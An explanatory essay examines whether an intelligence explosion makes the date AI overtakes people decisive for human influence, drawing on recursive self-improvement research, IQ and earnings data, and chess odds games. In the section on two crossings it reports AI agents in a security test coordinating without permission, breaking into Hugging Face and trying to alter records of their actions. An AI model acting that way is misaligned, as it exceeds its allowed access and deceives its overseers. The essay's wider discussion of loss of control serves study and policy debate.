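# Does an intelligence explosion make the date when AI surpasses people decisive for human influence?

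## The intelligence explosion and the argument about timing

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A more recent argument is that people can steer events only while AI is not far ahead of them, and that an explosion would put AI far ahead quickly. On this argument, the date when AI overtakes people therefore matters more than anything else about the transition.

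The current version of the argument for a deadline comes from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which twenty-two researchers published on September 28, 2026. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is quickly taking over AI research and development (R&D), and that full automation could compress years of progress into months or less. They warn, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

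The paper's authors include critics of the AI industry and people who run parts of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, appear beside Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. A programme on AI policy at the University of Cambridge published the paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* advises caution with forecasts from inside AI companies, since the companies gain from hype. That is fair for Pachocki and Clark, but it applies less to Hinton, who has left Google. Hype is also an odd explanation for a paper that calls for governments to have the power to halt its authors' own employers.

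Their argument starts from the number of people working on frontier AI today, which is only in the thousands. A company can run many copies of an AI system at once, so when AI matches the best researchers, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. These would build better successors, which would do the work of still more researchers. *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the white paper, gives its steepest projection. If AI did all AI R&D, and extra research effort kept yielding roughly the same returns as in the past, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Progress would reach the tenfold pace only at the end of that year and a half, which matters when estimating how much time is left.

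Chan and colleagues do not say that this will happen, and they acknowledge what could prevent it. Copying AI researchers does not give a company more graphics processors. Training one frontier model may take three months or more, and a million additional agents would not shorten the run because they would be waiting for the same machines. Good natural data may fall short of what training needs after 2028, and nobody yet knows whether synthetic data or tasks with checkable answers can fill the gap. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and if the difficulty rises faster than AI's skill at research, no explosion starts. According to Dong, Chan and colleagues accept that present productivity gains have not clearly passed the threshold for runaway acceleration.

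Chan and colleagues' recommendations to governments depend only on an intelligence explosion being possible. They ask for auditors inside the frontier companies and compulsory reports on how much R&D AI performs, how fast AI improves and whether it takes part in high-stakes research decisions. To let governments steer the process, they propose safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on capability growth, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary, with the verification tools ready beforehand. They also ask for emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass job losses and loss of control over AI.

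### Good's argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design machines better than people can. People built the first one, so a better designer than people should be able to improve on it, and the improved machine should be able to do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which brought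 it to a new generation of readers.

Good's steps imply that each machine will be better than the last, but they don't establish how large the improvements will be or how quickly they will come. Suppose the first machine improves on human design by one unit, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. The machines keep getting better, but the total improvement never reaches two units. Or suppose each new machine takes twenty years to build. Good's premises hold in both cases, but neither produces an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) identifies the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, as a neglected quantity on which the behaviour of the whole process depends.

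Good's view about timing was the opposite of today's. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Someone who accepts Good's mechanism can therefore still disagree with the white paper about whether an early date would save people or threaten them, depending on whether they think the machine would meet the condition about docility.

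### Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems do some or all of the work of designing and training their successors. Weak forms of it are ordinary. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count AI that creates or selects training data for the next model as RSI, and they think it plausible that this already happens. RSI leads to an explosion only if each round of improvement speeds up the next by enough to overcome the obstacles to further progress. If AI made research one and a half times as fast and the pace then stayed there, that would be RSI without continuing acceleration.

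Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity in finite time. Ord distinguishes such growth from a neglected class that is also faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. A looser sense that includes both is more useful for questions about human influence, because people could lose control of events well before growth became infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the growth curve into an S long before infinity, but people could still lose control if the curve flattened far above human ability.

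Superintelligence is the far end of the process. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that, in virtually all fields, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. These levels are far apart, and the phrase "AI overtakes people" could refer to almost any point between them.

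The crossing date is the date when AI matches the best people at a stated range of work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect an abrupt jump call it a "fast takeoff" or, informally, "FOOM". The date and the speed can vary independently. AI could match the best researchers in 2028 and take ten years to far surpass them, or match them in 2035 and take six months, which would leave people less time to react despite the later crossing.

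### Two crossings

The date when AI surpasses people depends on which work is meant. AI may well surpass people at AI research some years before it does so at nearly all cognitive work. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where code runs at once and researchers can score a model's ability without waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and that AI research has the same properties. The comparison with fields such as mathematics is weaker for the largest experiments, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas a training run can take three months to produce a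 result.

In December 2026, AI is already far ahead of people in some kinds of work and behind them in others. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours and settled a Millennium Prize problem; in 2023, Patel recalls, a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and has found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. AI agents also work in large groups, though not always as their makers intend. During a security test in an isolated environment, about 1,200 of OpenAI's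 agents coordinated without permission, reached the internet, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Yet *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) rejects as "totally wrong" the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, although Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel thinks current models are less productive in real jobs because they lack basic abilities to learn.

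So the first crossing could come while people still do most of the world's negotiating, managing and governing better than any machine. Outsiders might not notice it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in January 2026 that evidence on the automation of AI R&D comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said the crossing was near and asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research.

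### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the timing argument has four premises:

1. Human influence falls as the capability gap grows. (Human influence is how much difference human choices still make to what happens; the capability gap is how far AI is ahead of people at a stated kind of task.)
2. After the crossing, self-improvement widens the gap quickly.
3. People cannot respond within the time left.
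4. No other variable matters as much as the crossing date.

The word "crossing" can mean different things in different premises. In premise 2, it means surpassing people at AI research, which drives the loop. Premise 1 is most plausible if it means surpassing them at a much wider range of abilities, including persuasion, strategy and running institutions. An AI system that writes better training code than people do does not immediately gain an advantage over a parliament. The two premises fit together only if superhuman ability at AI research soon leads to superhuman ability at most other things. Chan and colleagues consider this possible, and the argument should include this assumption explicitly.

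The white paper lends some support to each of the first three premises. For premise 1, it predicts that as people take a smaller part in AI R&D, they will lose both the occasions and the expertise to find and correct faults in AI systems. This is one way a capability gap could lead to a loss of influence. The feedback loop supports premise 2, though its likelihood is contested. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), self-sustaining acceleration from software alone appeared in 49% of cases. The case for premise 3 is that legal, institutional and physical safeguards take years to build. None of this is proof, so the claim is only that "the window for action may close".

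Suppose, though, that all three are true. A little arithmetic shows how far they reach. Let *T* be the crossing date for AI research, *L* the time from then until a given action can no longer change the outcome much (the point of no return for that action), and *R* the time the action needs to take effect. The latest moment to begin is then

latest start = *T* + *L* − *R*.

Premise 3 means that *R* is larger than *L*, so the latest possible start falls before *T*. If a treaty on AI needs two years to work and only six months remain after the crossing, governments must begin at least eighteen months before it. Premises 1 to 3 together show only that action must begin before the crossing. Since nobody knows *T*, and the crossing may be hard to see from outside, the practical advice is to begin early.

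Premise 4 does not follow. In the treaty example, postponing the crossing by a year gives governments twelve more months to begin. They would gain the same twelve months if preparation cut the treaty's lead time from two years to one, or if a slower takeoff stretched the period after the crossing from six months to eighteen. A town below a failing dam must evacuate before the dam breaks, but having a road out may matter more than the date of the break.

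Someone defending premise 4 would have to show that the crossing date varies more than the other two quantities across possible futures, that it is the only one people can change, or that changing it brings benefits the formula leaves out. The white paper makes none of these arguments. Its list includes a speed limit on capability growth, which would lengthen *L*, and emergency plans and verification tools prepared in advance, which would shorten *R*. The wider debate puts more weight on the date. Smith reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether RSI is near and whether to slow AI down before RSI arrives, and has come to doubt that this is the right discussion to have.

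## What IQ comparisons say about the distance between people and AI

The timing argument assumes that human influence falls as the capability gap between people and AI grows. Testing this assumption requires an estimate of the gap, which people often give in IQ points. But IQ ranks people, and it stops working a short distance above the cleverest of them. It therefore gives little support to the impression that an AI with an IQ of 200 would be slightly cleverer than the cleverest person alive, or that one with an IQ of 1,000 would be close to all-powerful.

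### A rank among people

To make an IQ test, psychologists give the same questions to a large sample of people and put them in order of their results. They then fit this order to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which someone exceeds the average, then

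IQ = 100 + 15*z*.

A person who scores higher than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115. An IQ of 130 puts someone in the top 2.3%, and about one person in 740 reaches 145.

The score therefore depends on the comparison group and on where the testers draw the lines. The Finnish army marks its conscripts on a nine-point version of the same scale, with 5 as the average. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) describes how the army left the borders between the marks unchanged for many years while the conscripts' answers slowly improved. The average mark rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87. The army then apparently redrew the borders in 1996, and the average dropped to 5.17 from one test year to the next, although the conscripts were still improving on every part of the test.

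A rank also doesn't show how far apart two people are, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. IQ tests convert ranks into scores using a bell curve, but psychologists chose that curve, so the step from 100 to 115 doesn't necessarily add as much ability as the step from 145 to 160.

An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100)/15 = 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high. With a little over eight billion people in the world, the most likely number with an IQ of 200 is zero, and psychologists could not find a large enough sample to learn which test result should count as 200. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, or about one person in 10^784, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Such a score is a rank in a population that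 could not exist, and it has no defined meaning as a level of ability. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu's estimate that genetic engineering could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, and describes this as an IQ of about 1,000. On the usual scale it would be 1,600. The difference does not affect the discussion, because nobody can say what a person with either score would do.

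Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. At best, they say, scores on verbal and visual puzzles correlate with a wider set of abilities only in humans. A person who is good at such puzzles can probably also learn a new job quickly, but a machine may be excellent at them and hopeless at the job.

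### The village idiot and Einstein

If IQ cannot measure the distance between people and AI, a scale for minds in general might. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, drew one in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He observes that in everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His chart instead puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that runs far to the right, with the last two almost touching. He places those two so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are small adjustments to the same brain design, whereas the chimpanzee's brain differs in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged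 "way off on the right".

Alexander spells out what the chart implies about time. Suppose AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. It might then reach the level of an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's level on January 2. People would not have years of working with mediocre AI, in which they could learn from its mistakes while it was still easy to correct. If this were right, the crossing date would matter a great deal, because almost everything would change within a day or two of it.

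But even if intelligence far above Einstein's is possible, AI could still take a long time to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, made this objection in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). In a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some might go at hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because they have a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could repair a slow one in an afternoon, since nearly all the design work is already in it. But an inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour can't conclude that it will soon go at hundreds.

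People of low ability may likewise have much the same brain design as everyone else, with some damage. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability whether or not a better brain was hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of the dead long ago without quickly surpassing the living. This removes the main reason to expect AI to cross the human range in a moment, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. Any such reason has to come from what machines have done.

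AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects older cases in which programs took decades to go from weak human play to the best. Chess programs needed roughly forty years to go from a weak amateur's rating of 1,300 to the world champion's 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 another beat the second-highest-rated player in history. People also differ a great deal in some kinds of intellectual work. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones.

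The data behind these figures stop in the early 2010s, come mostly from board games, and cover only narrow programs. The differences between human players also partly reflect practice, as AI Impacts acknowledges, since a chess champion has spent years on the game and a beginner has not. Go soon provided a much faster case. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch by playing against itself and passed every human player after three days. The figure of 25 years for Go includes the time people spent finding the method, while the three days count only the time the finished method needed to run. An intelligence explosion would shorten the search for methods, because AI would be doing the searching.

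Language models then provided a test of Yudkowsky's chart on much broader abilities. Critics said the chart had failed, because the models had spent years between the village idiot and Einstein, useful for some work and unreliable at the rest. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated this distance, but replied that it was still less than 7% (about five years and three months) of AI's 75-year journey. He added that the models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

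Mathematics fits that reply fairly well. In 2023 language models were still unreliable at arithmetic, and by 2026 AI was settling questions that had been open for decades. That took three years, compared with forty for chess. But the timing argument depends on how long the crossing lasts relative to the time people need to respond, and by that standard Yudkowsky's concession is larger than 7% sounds. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate could be finished during a five-year crossing but not during a one-day crossing.

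The five years may also be specific to how language models are trained. They learn first by imitating human writing, and the internet has far more writing at an ordinary level than at the level of the best specialists. Imitation could therefore bring a model into the human range quickly and leave it there for a while. An AI that learned in another way, or did its own research, might not slow down at the same point.

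### Progress in units

Part of the disagreement over the chart is about units. Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. Which gap is wider depends on whether we divide these values or subtract them. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to person as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but smaller as a difference (2 units against 5).

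The same difficulty affects measurements of AI progress. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, a more basic quantity that statisticians define so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Over forty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line from 1,300 to 2,800, or 37.5 points a year. In the usual rating formula, every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the programs' strength grew by about 24% a year, and their odds against an unchanging opponent rose more than five-thousandfold. It would be accurate to say either that chess AI improved at a steady pace or that it improved exponentially.

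Some measures can become infinite even when nothing remarkable is happening. Suppose an AI system gets 99 tasks in 100 right, then 999 in 1,000, then 9,999 in 10,000. Its success rate has risen by less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks between mistakes has gone from 100 to 10,000. If the system made no mistakes, its success rate would be 100% and the number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite. Ord uses a similar example to warn that a dramatic curve may come from the choice of measure. There is also no agreed measure of intelligence. Researchers disagree even on whether intelligence means being able to do many things or being able to learn them from little data and computing power.

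However, the order of two players at a single task is the same on every sensible scale. If a program has overtaken the world chess champion in rating points, it has also overtaken the champion in strength. So the date when AI surpasses people at one well-defined task doesn't depend on the units, but the size of the gap afterwards does, and so does any claim that the gap's growth is accelerating. The premise about human influence refers to the size of the gap, so anyone who relies on it has to say which gap they mean (such as the odds of winning a contest or the cost of doing the same work) and show that influence falls as that gap grows.

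### Many crossings

Even the date when AI surpasses people becomes uncertain when several abilities count, because it depends on how they are combined. An AI might be three times as good as the best people at AI research but only three-tenths as good at running an organisation. If the best people score 1 on each, the AI's average score is 1.65, which puts it ahead. Someone who thinks a serious weakness should weigh more might instead multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives 0.95 and puts the AI behind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that reduces a mind's abilities to one number, another formula is about equally plausible and gives a very different result.

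Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because the possible goals and environments are countless, minds can differ along countless dimensions. Human abilities come in a familiar pattern, so people expect a colleague who can prove a hard theorem to be able to count the chairs in a room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman performance in a pattern that no person has, sometimes within a single subject.

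An image recognition program can identify objects correctly under a huge range of conditions and then fail on a picture altered so slightly that no human eye can see the change. Experiments found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, though critics had earlier taken the failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. So a silly mistake or a brilliant result does not show that an AI is far behind or far ahead of people overall.

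On this view, AI will surpass people at different kinds of work at different times, some perhaps decades apart. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for AI to become just like them before they worry about superintelligence may never see that happen. The timing argument has a similar weakness if it treats "the date when AI surpasses people" as a single event. An AI that surpasses people at finding flaws in software may threaten a power grid while it is still a poor negotiator. People would then lose influence over some things well before others.

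Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. Their argument does not establish this, because AI's abilities could be uneven and still all exceed people's. Unevenness also does not ensure that AI will surpass people in different abilities at widely spaced times. If AI became very good at AI research and used that skill to repair its own weaknesses one after another, it might surpass people in the remaining abilities within months.

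### IQ and power among people

Even if someone found a good scale, it would be unclear whether being higher on it brings power. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that it does not bring much. If the brain determined what a person could do, he reasoned, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. In a passage quoted in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he explains that what a mind can achieve depends on its surroundings. He argues that a clever person raised in the jungle, without language, books or colleagues, would achieve little, and that an AI with a superhuman brain would depend on its circumstances too.

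The Nordic countries have unusually good data for checking the human half of this argument, because their armies tested the ability of most young men. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the test results of 59,000 Swedish men with their success at work. Men with higher ability earned clearly more overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that the researchers suspect luck and family background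 explain much of the difference. They caution that the results cover only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills.

Chief executives have more direct power than most high earners. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the Swedish army's records on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability (an IQ of about 114) and the top 0.1% in income. Noncognitive ability best predicted who became a chief executive, but it still left most of the outcome unexplained. Army psychologists had judged it at age 18 from an interview about qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large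 companies received.

Terviö looked for the Swedish plateau in Finnish army records and did not find it. In Finland the link between ability and earnings grew steeper near the top, even though the wage data grouped the highest earners together, which should have hidden such a rise. Terviö calls the draft very preliminary and the difference between the two countries a mystery. The findings differ more on the shape of the curve than on its height, since in Finland, too, the top 1% of earners were on average only at about the 80th percentile in cognitive ability.

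The plateau is also limited evidence about Chollet's argument because it describes how able the top earners are, whereas his argument is about how far ability gets people. People of extreme ability are rare, so they can be much more likely to succeed than others and still be a minority of those who do. Among the Swedish heads of large companies in Adams and colleagues' data, 17% belonged to the top 4% in cognitive ability, which means a man in that top 4% was about five times as likely to run a large company as a man from the rest of the population. When Terviö compared average earnings at each level of ability in the Finnish data, they rose with ability all the way up. The effect of ability is larger for invention. In a Finnish study that Terviö cites, about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, against less than 1% of those below the median.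 AI research resembles invention more than it resembles running a company, so the data on chief executives may understate how much ability matters in research.

Chollet is right, then, that high intelligence gives a person far less than proportionate power, although it improves the odds a good deal. The inference from people to AI is much weaker. In the reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objects that people are too alike to serve as evidence about other minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. It also could not have contained much new machinery, because complex machinery spreads only when nearly everyone already has its parts. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each of them, only about one person in a thousand inherits all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024), so natural selection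 can hardly favour it. Yudkowsky adds that someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have seen that the cleverest of them built no rockets and wrongly concluded that no human would walk on the Moon.

The chimpanzee comparison is a strong argument that intelligence can bring a mind great power, but it is less useful for estimating how much power a given gap would bring, or how soon. People had no rockets 10,000 years ago either. Their descendants reached the Moon with the help of writing, schools, trade and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which is what Chollet means by surroundings. An AI would start with most of that knowledge, because it learns from what people have written down. That may greatly shorten the time a superior mind needs to gain power, but the chimpanzee comparison can't be used to estimate by how much.

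The Nordic studies cannot show it either, and their scores stop distinguishing between men well within the human range. The Swedish army, like the Finnish one, marked conscripts on a nine-point scale, and the top mark began at 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 126. Men with IQs of 127 and 160 would both have received a 9. These scores cannot show how careers change as IQ rises above 126, let alone beyond the level of the cleverest person who ever lived.

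Much of what could give AI an advantage is also missing from the records. Each man in them had one body and an ordinary working day, and an able man's rivals for the top jobs were often as able as he was. None of them could make a million copies of himself and set them all to work on the same problem. An AI with an IQ of 114, the median for Swedish chief executives, could do that if it had enough computers.

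## How a gap in ability turns into a loss of human influence

People influence events by winning contests, contributing to joint work, earning money and holding rights that others respect. The timing argument's first premise, that this influence falls as the capability gap grows, could be true of only some of these sources. For contests and joint work, the most precise evidence comes from chess, where machines have had the advantage since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

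### Contests

Chess ratings, or Elo ratings, also predict results. If the weaker player trails by *d* rating points, and a draw counts as half a win, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

At a gap of 200 rating points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or 24%. It falls to 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. The first 200 points lower the expected score from 50% to 24%, while widening the gap from 800 to 1,000 lowers it by less than one percentage point. In an equal contest, people therefore lose most of their chances soon after AI overtakes them, and it makes little difference whether the gap later becomes large or enormous.

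But people would start with an advantage, because they own the world's land, factories and weapons, while AI owns nothing. Chess players can imitate this situation by having the stronger side start without a piece, a handicap called "odds". *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on chess algorithms, notes that before 2023 even the top engines, starting without a piece, could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, the level of a strong amateur.

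Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how quickly chess engines improved at playing grandmasters without one of their knights. Komodo Dragon, an older engine, had played three such matches, winning three games, drawing eight and losing ten. In 2024 a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero, also without a knight, played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two.

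Much of the engine's improvement at overcoming the same handicap came from special training. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, which is a poor way to choose moves in a lost position. Leela's developers trained the new version with a model of how people play, so it learned to steer towards positions where people make mistakes.

In slow games, a strong player with an extra rook can still match Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 tournament in which Leela played 31 games without a rook. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap versions of Leela, estimates from these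 results that a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

The best chess engines are rated about 3600, roughly 1200 points above a player rated 2400, and an extra rook makes up for that gap. Without the rook, the player could expect to score 0.1% of the points. The comparison is approximate because engine ratings come from games against other engines.

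An extra rook helps people much less when they have to play quickly. In games of about three minutes a side, Leela without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman puts the effect of the faster pace at about 600 rating points. He reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost blitz matches 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. The grandmaster Liang won none of ten blitz games with an extra knight, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concludes that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive. Outside chess, too, resources are less useful to people who have no time to decide how to use them.

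In fast games, even a very large handicap may not be enough for a person to beat an engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to achieve a winning score in blitz against an engine that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded, by 20–14. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, claimed that a computer could not beat the human champion after giving up a queen. That may still be true of slow chess, but in bullet, which is faster than blitz, Nakamura only drew a match in which he had an extra queen.

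Results from casual online games probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of such games, suggests that people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, and that people copy the engine's fast play. The Jerusalem players had prize money and plenty of time, so their results are better evidence. A commenter on the analysis who had hardly played chess eventually beat an engine without bishops or knights by exchanging pieces whenever possible. With few pieces left, the engine had so few moves that the beginner could check every one. People may likewise do better against a more capable AI if they can limit its options.

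Extra resources can therefore offset a large gap in ability, but they offset less of it as the pace quickens or the AI learns to exploit its opponents' weaknesses. In one respect, chess overstates how long this protection would last, because an engine that starts without a rook can't get it back or recruit its opponent's pieces. An AI with access to markets and people might earn money to buy the resources it lacks and persuade some of its opponents to change sides.

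### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

In other ways, ability matters more in chess than in the real world. Both players can see the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and every move takes effect at once. Outside games, events are hard to predict, and many actions take a fixed amount of time no matter how clever the person or machine taking them is.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that prediction errors grow the further ahead anyone looks, until extra computing power no longer helps. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, halving the initial measurement errors extends the forecast by only two days. Making them a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If human societies are as unpredictable as the weather, even an extremely intelligent AI could not plan far ahead in detail.

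*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) replies that a limit on prediction does not imply that people are near it. Its best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The most accurate volunteers, called "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away better than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away. They also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. The superforecasters had ordinary human brains, and most knew little about the subjects in advance.

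That makes it likely that AI could forecast months ahead better than nearly everyone. The case that it could forecast much further ahead is weaker. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later led the project, found in an earlier study of political and economic forecasts that experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. But an AI system competing with people would only need to see somewhat further ahead than they do, as the superforecasters did, rather than decades ahead.

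The other limit is physical delay. A cleverer chemist may choose better experiments, but the chemicals react no faster. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who must choose which ideas to test. A fraction *r* of the available ideas would bring progress. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea, and otherwise picks at random, so the chance that a test brings progress is

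β + (1 − β)*r*.

In this model, β stands for intelligence. If one idea in ten is good, an AI with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests, and a person with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19%. Each test takes the same time for both, so the AI makes progress 4.8 times as fast. The AI's advantage grows if good ideas are rarer, but it can't exceed nine times (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were fast, and 902 when tests were a hundred times slower.

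The ceiling is nine only if people already pick the best idea one time in ten. If they do so one time in a thousand, the ceiling is 900. A very able AI would also probably try to test several ideas at once, invent cheaper tests, and replace experiments with calculations, but Luuk's simulated researcher can do none of these. The simulations are good evidence that physical experiments would slow AI down, but they can't establish by how much.

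Second Thoughts considers both a threefold and a thousandfold AI advantage over people possible in AI research. The lower figure would be right if progress comes mostly from many routine experiments, and the higher one if people keep missing breakthroughs they could already find using existing data. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support the higher figure for work that needs no experiments, but they provide little evidence about chemistry or medicine.

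Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, where tests are fast. The limits therefore protect human influence less there than in physical work. To change how people build power stations, an AI would have to wait for concrete to set, but it could try thousands of versions of a message in a day to change what people read.

### Joint work

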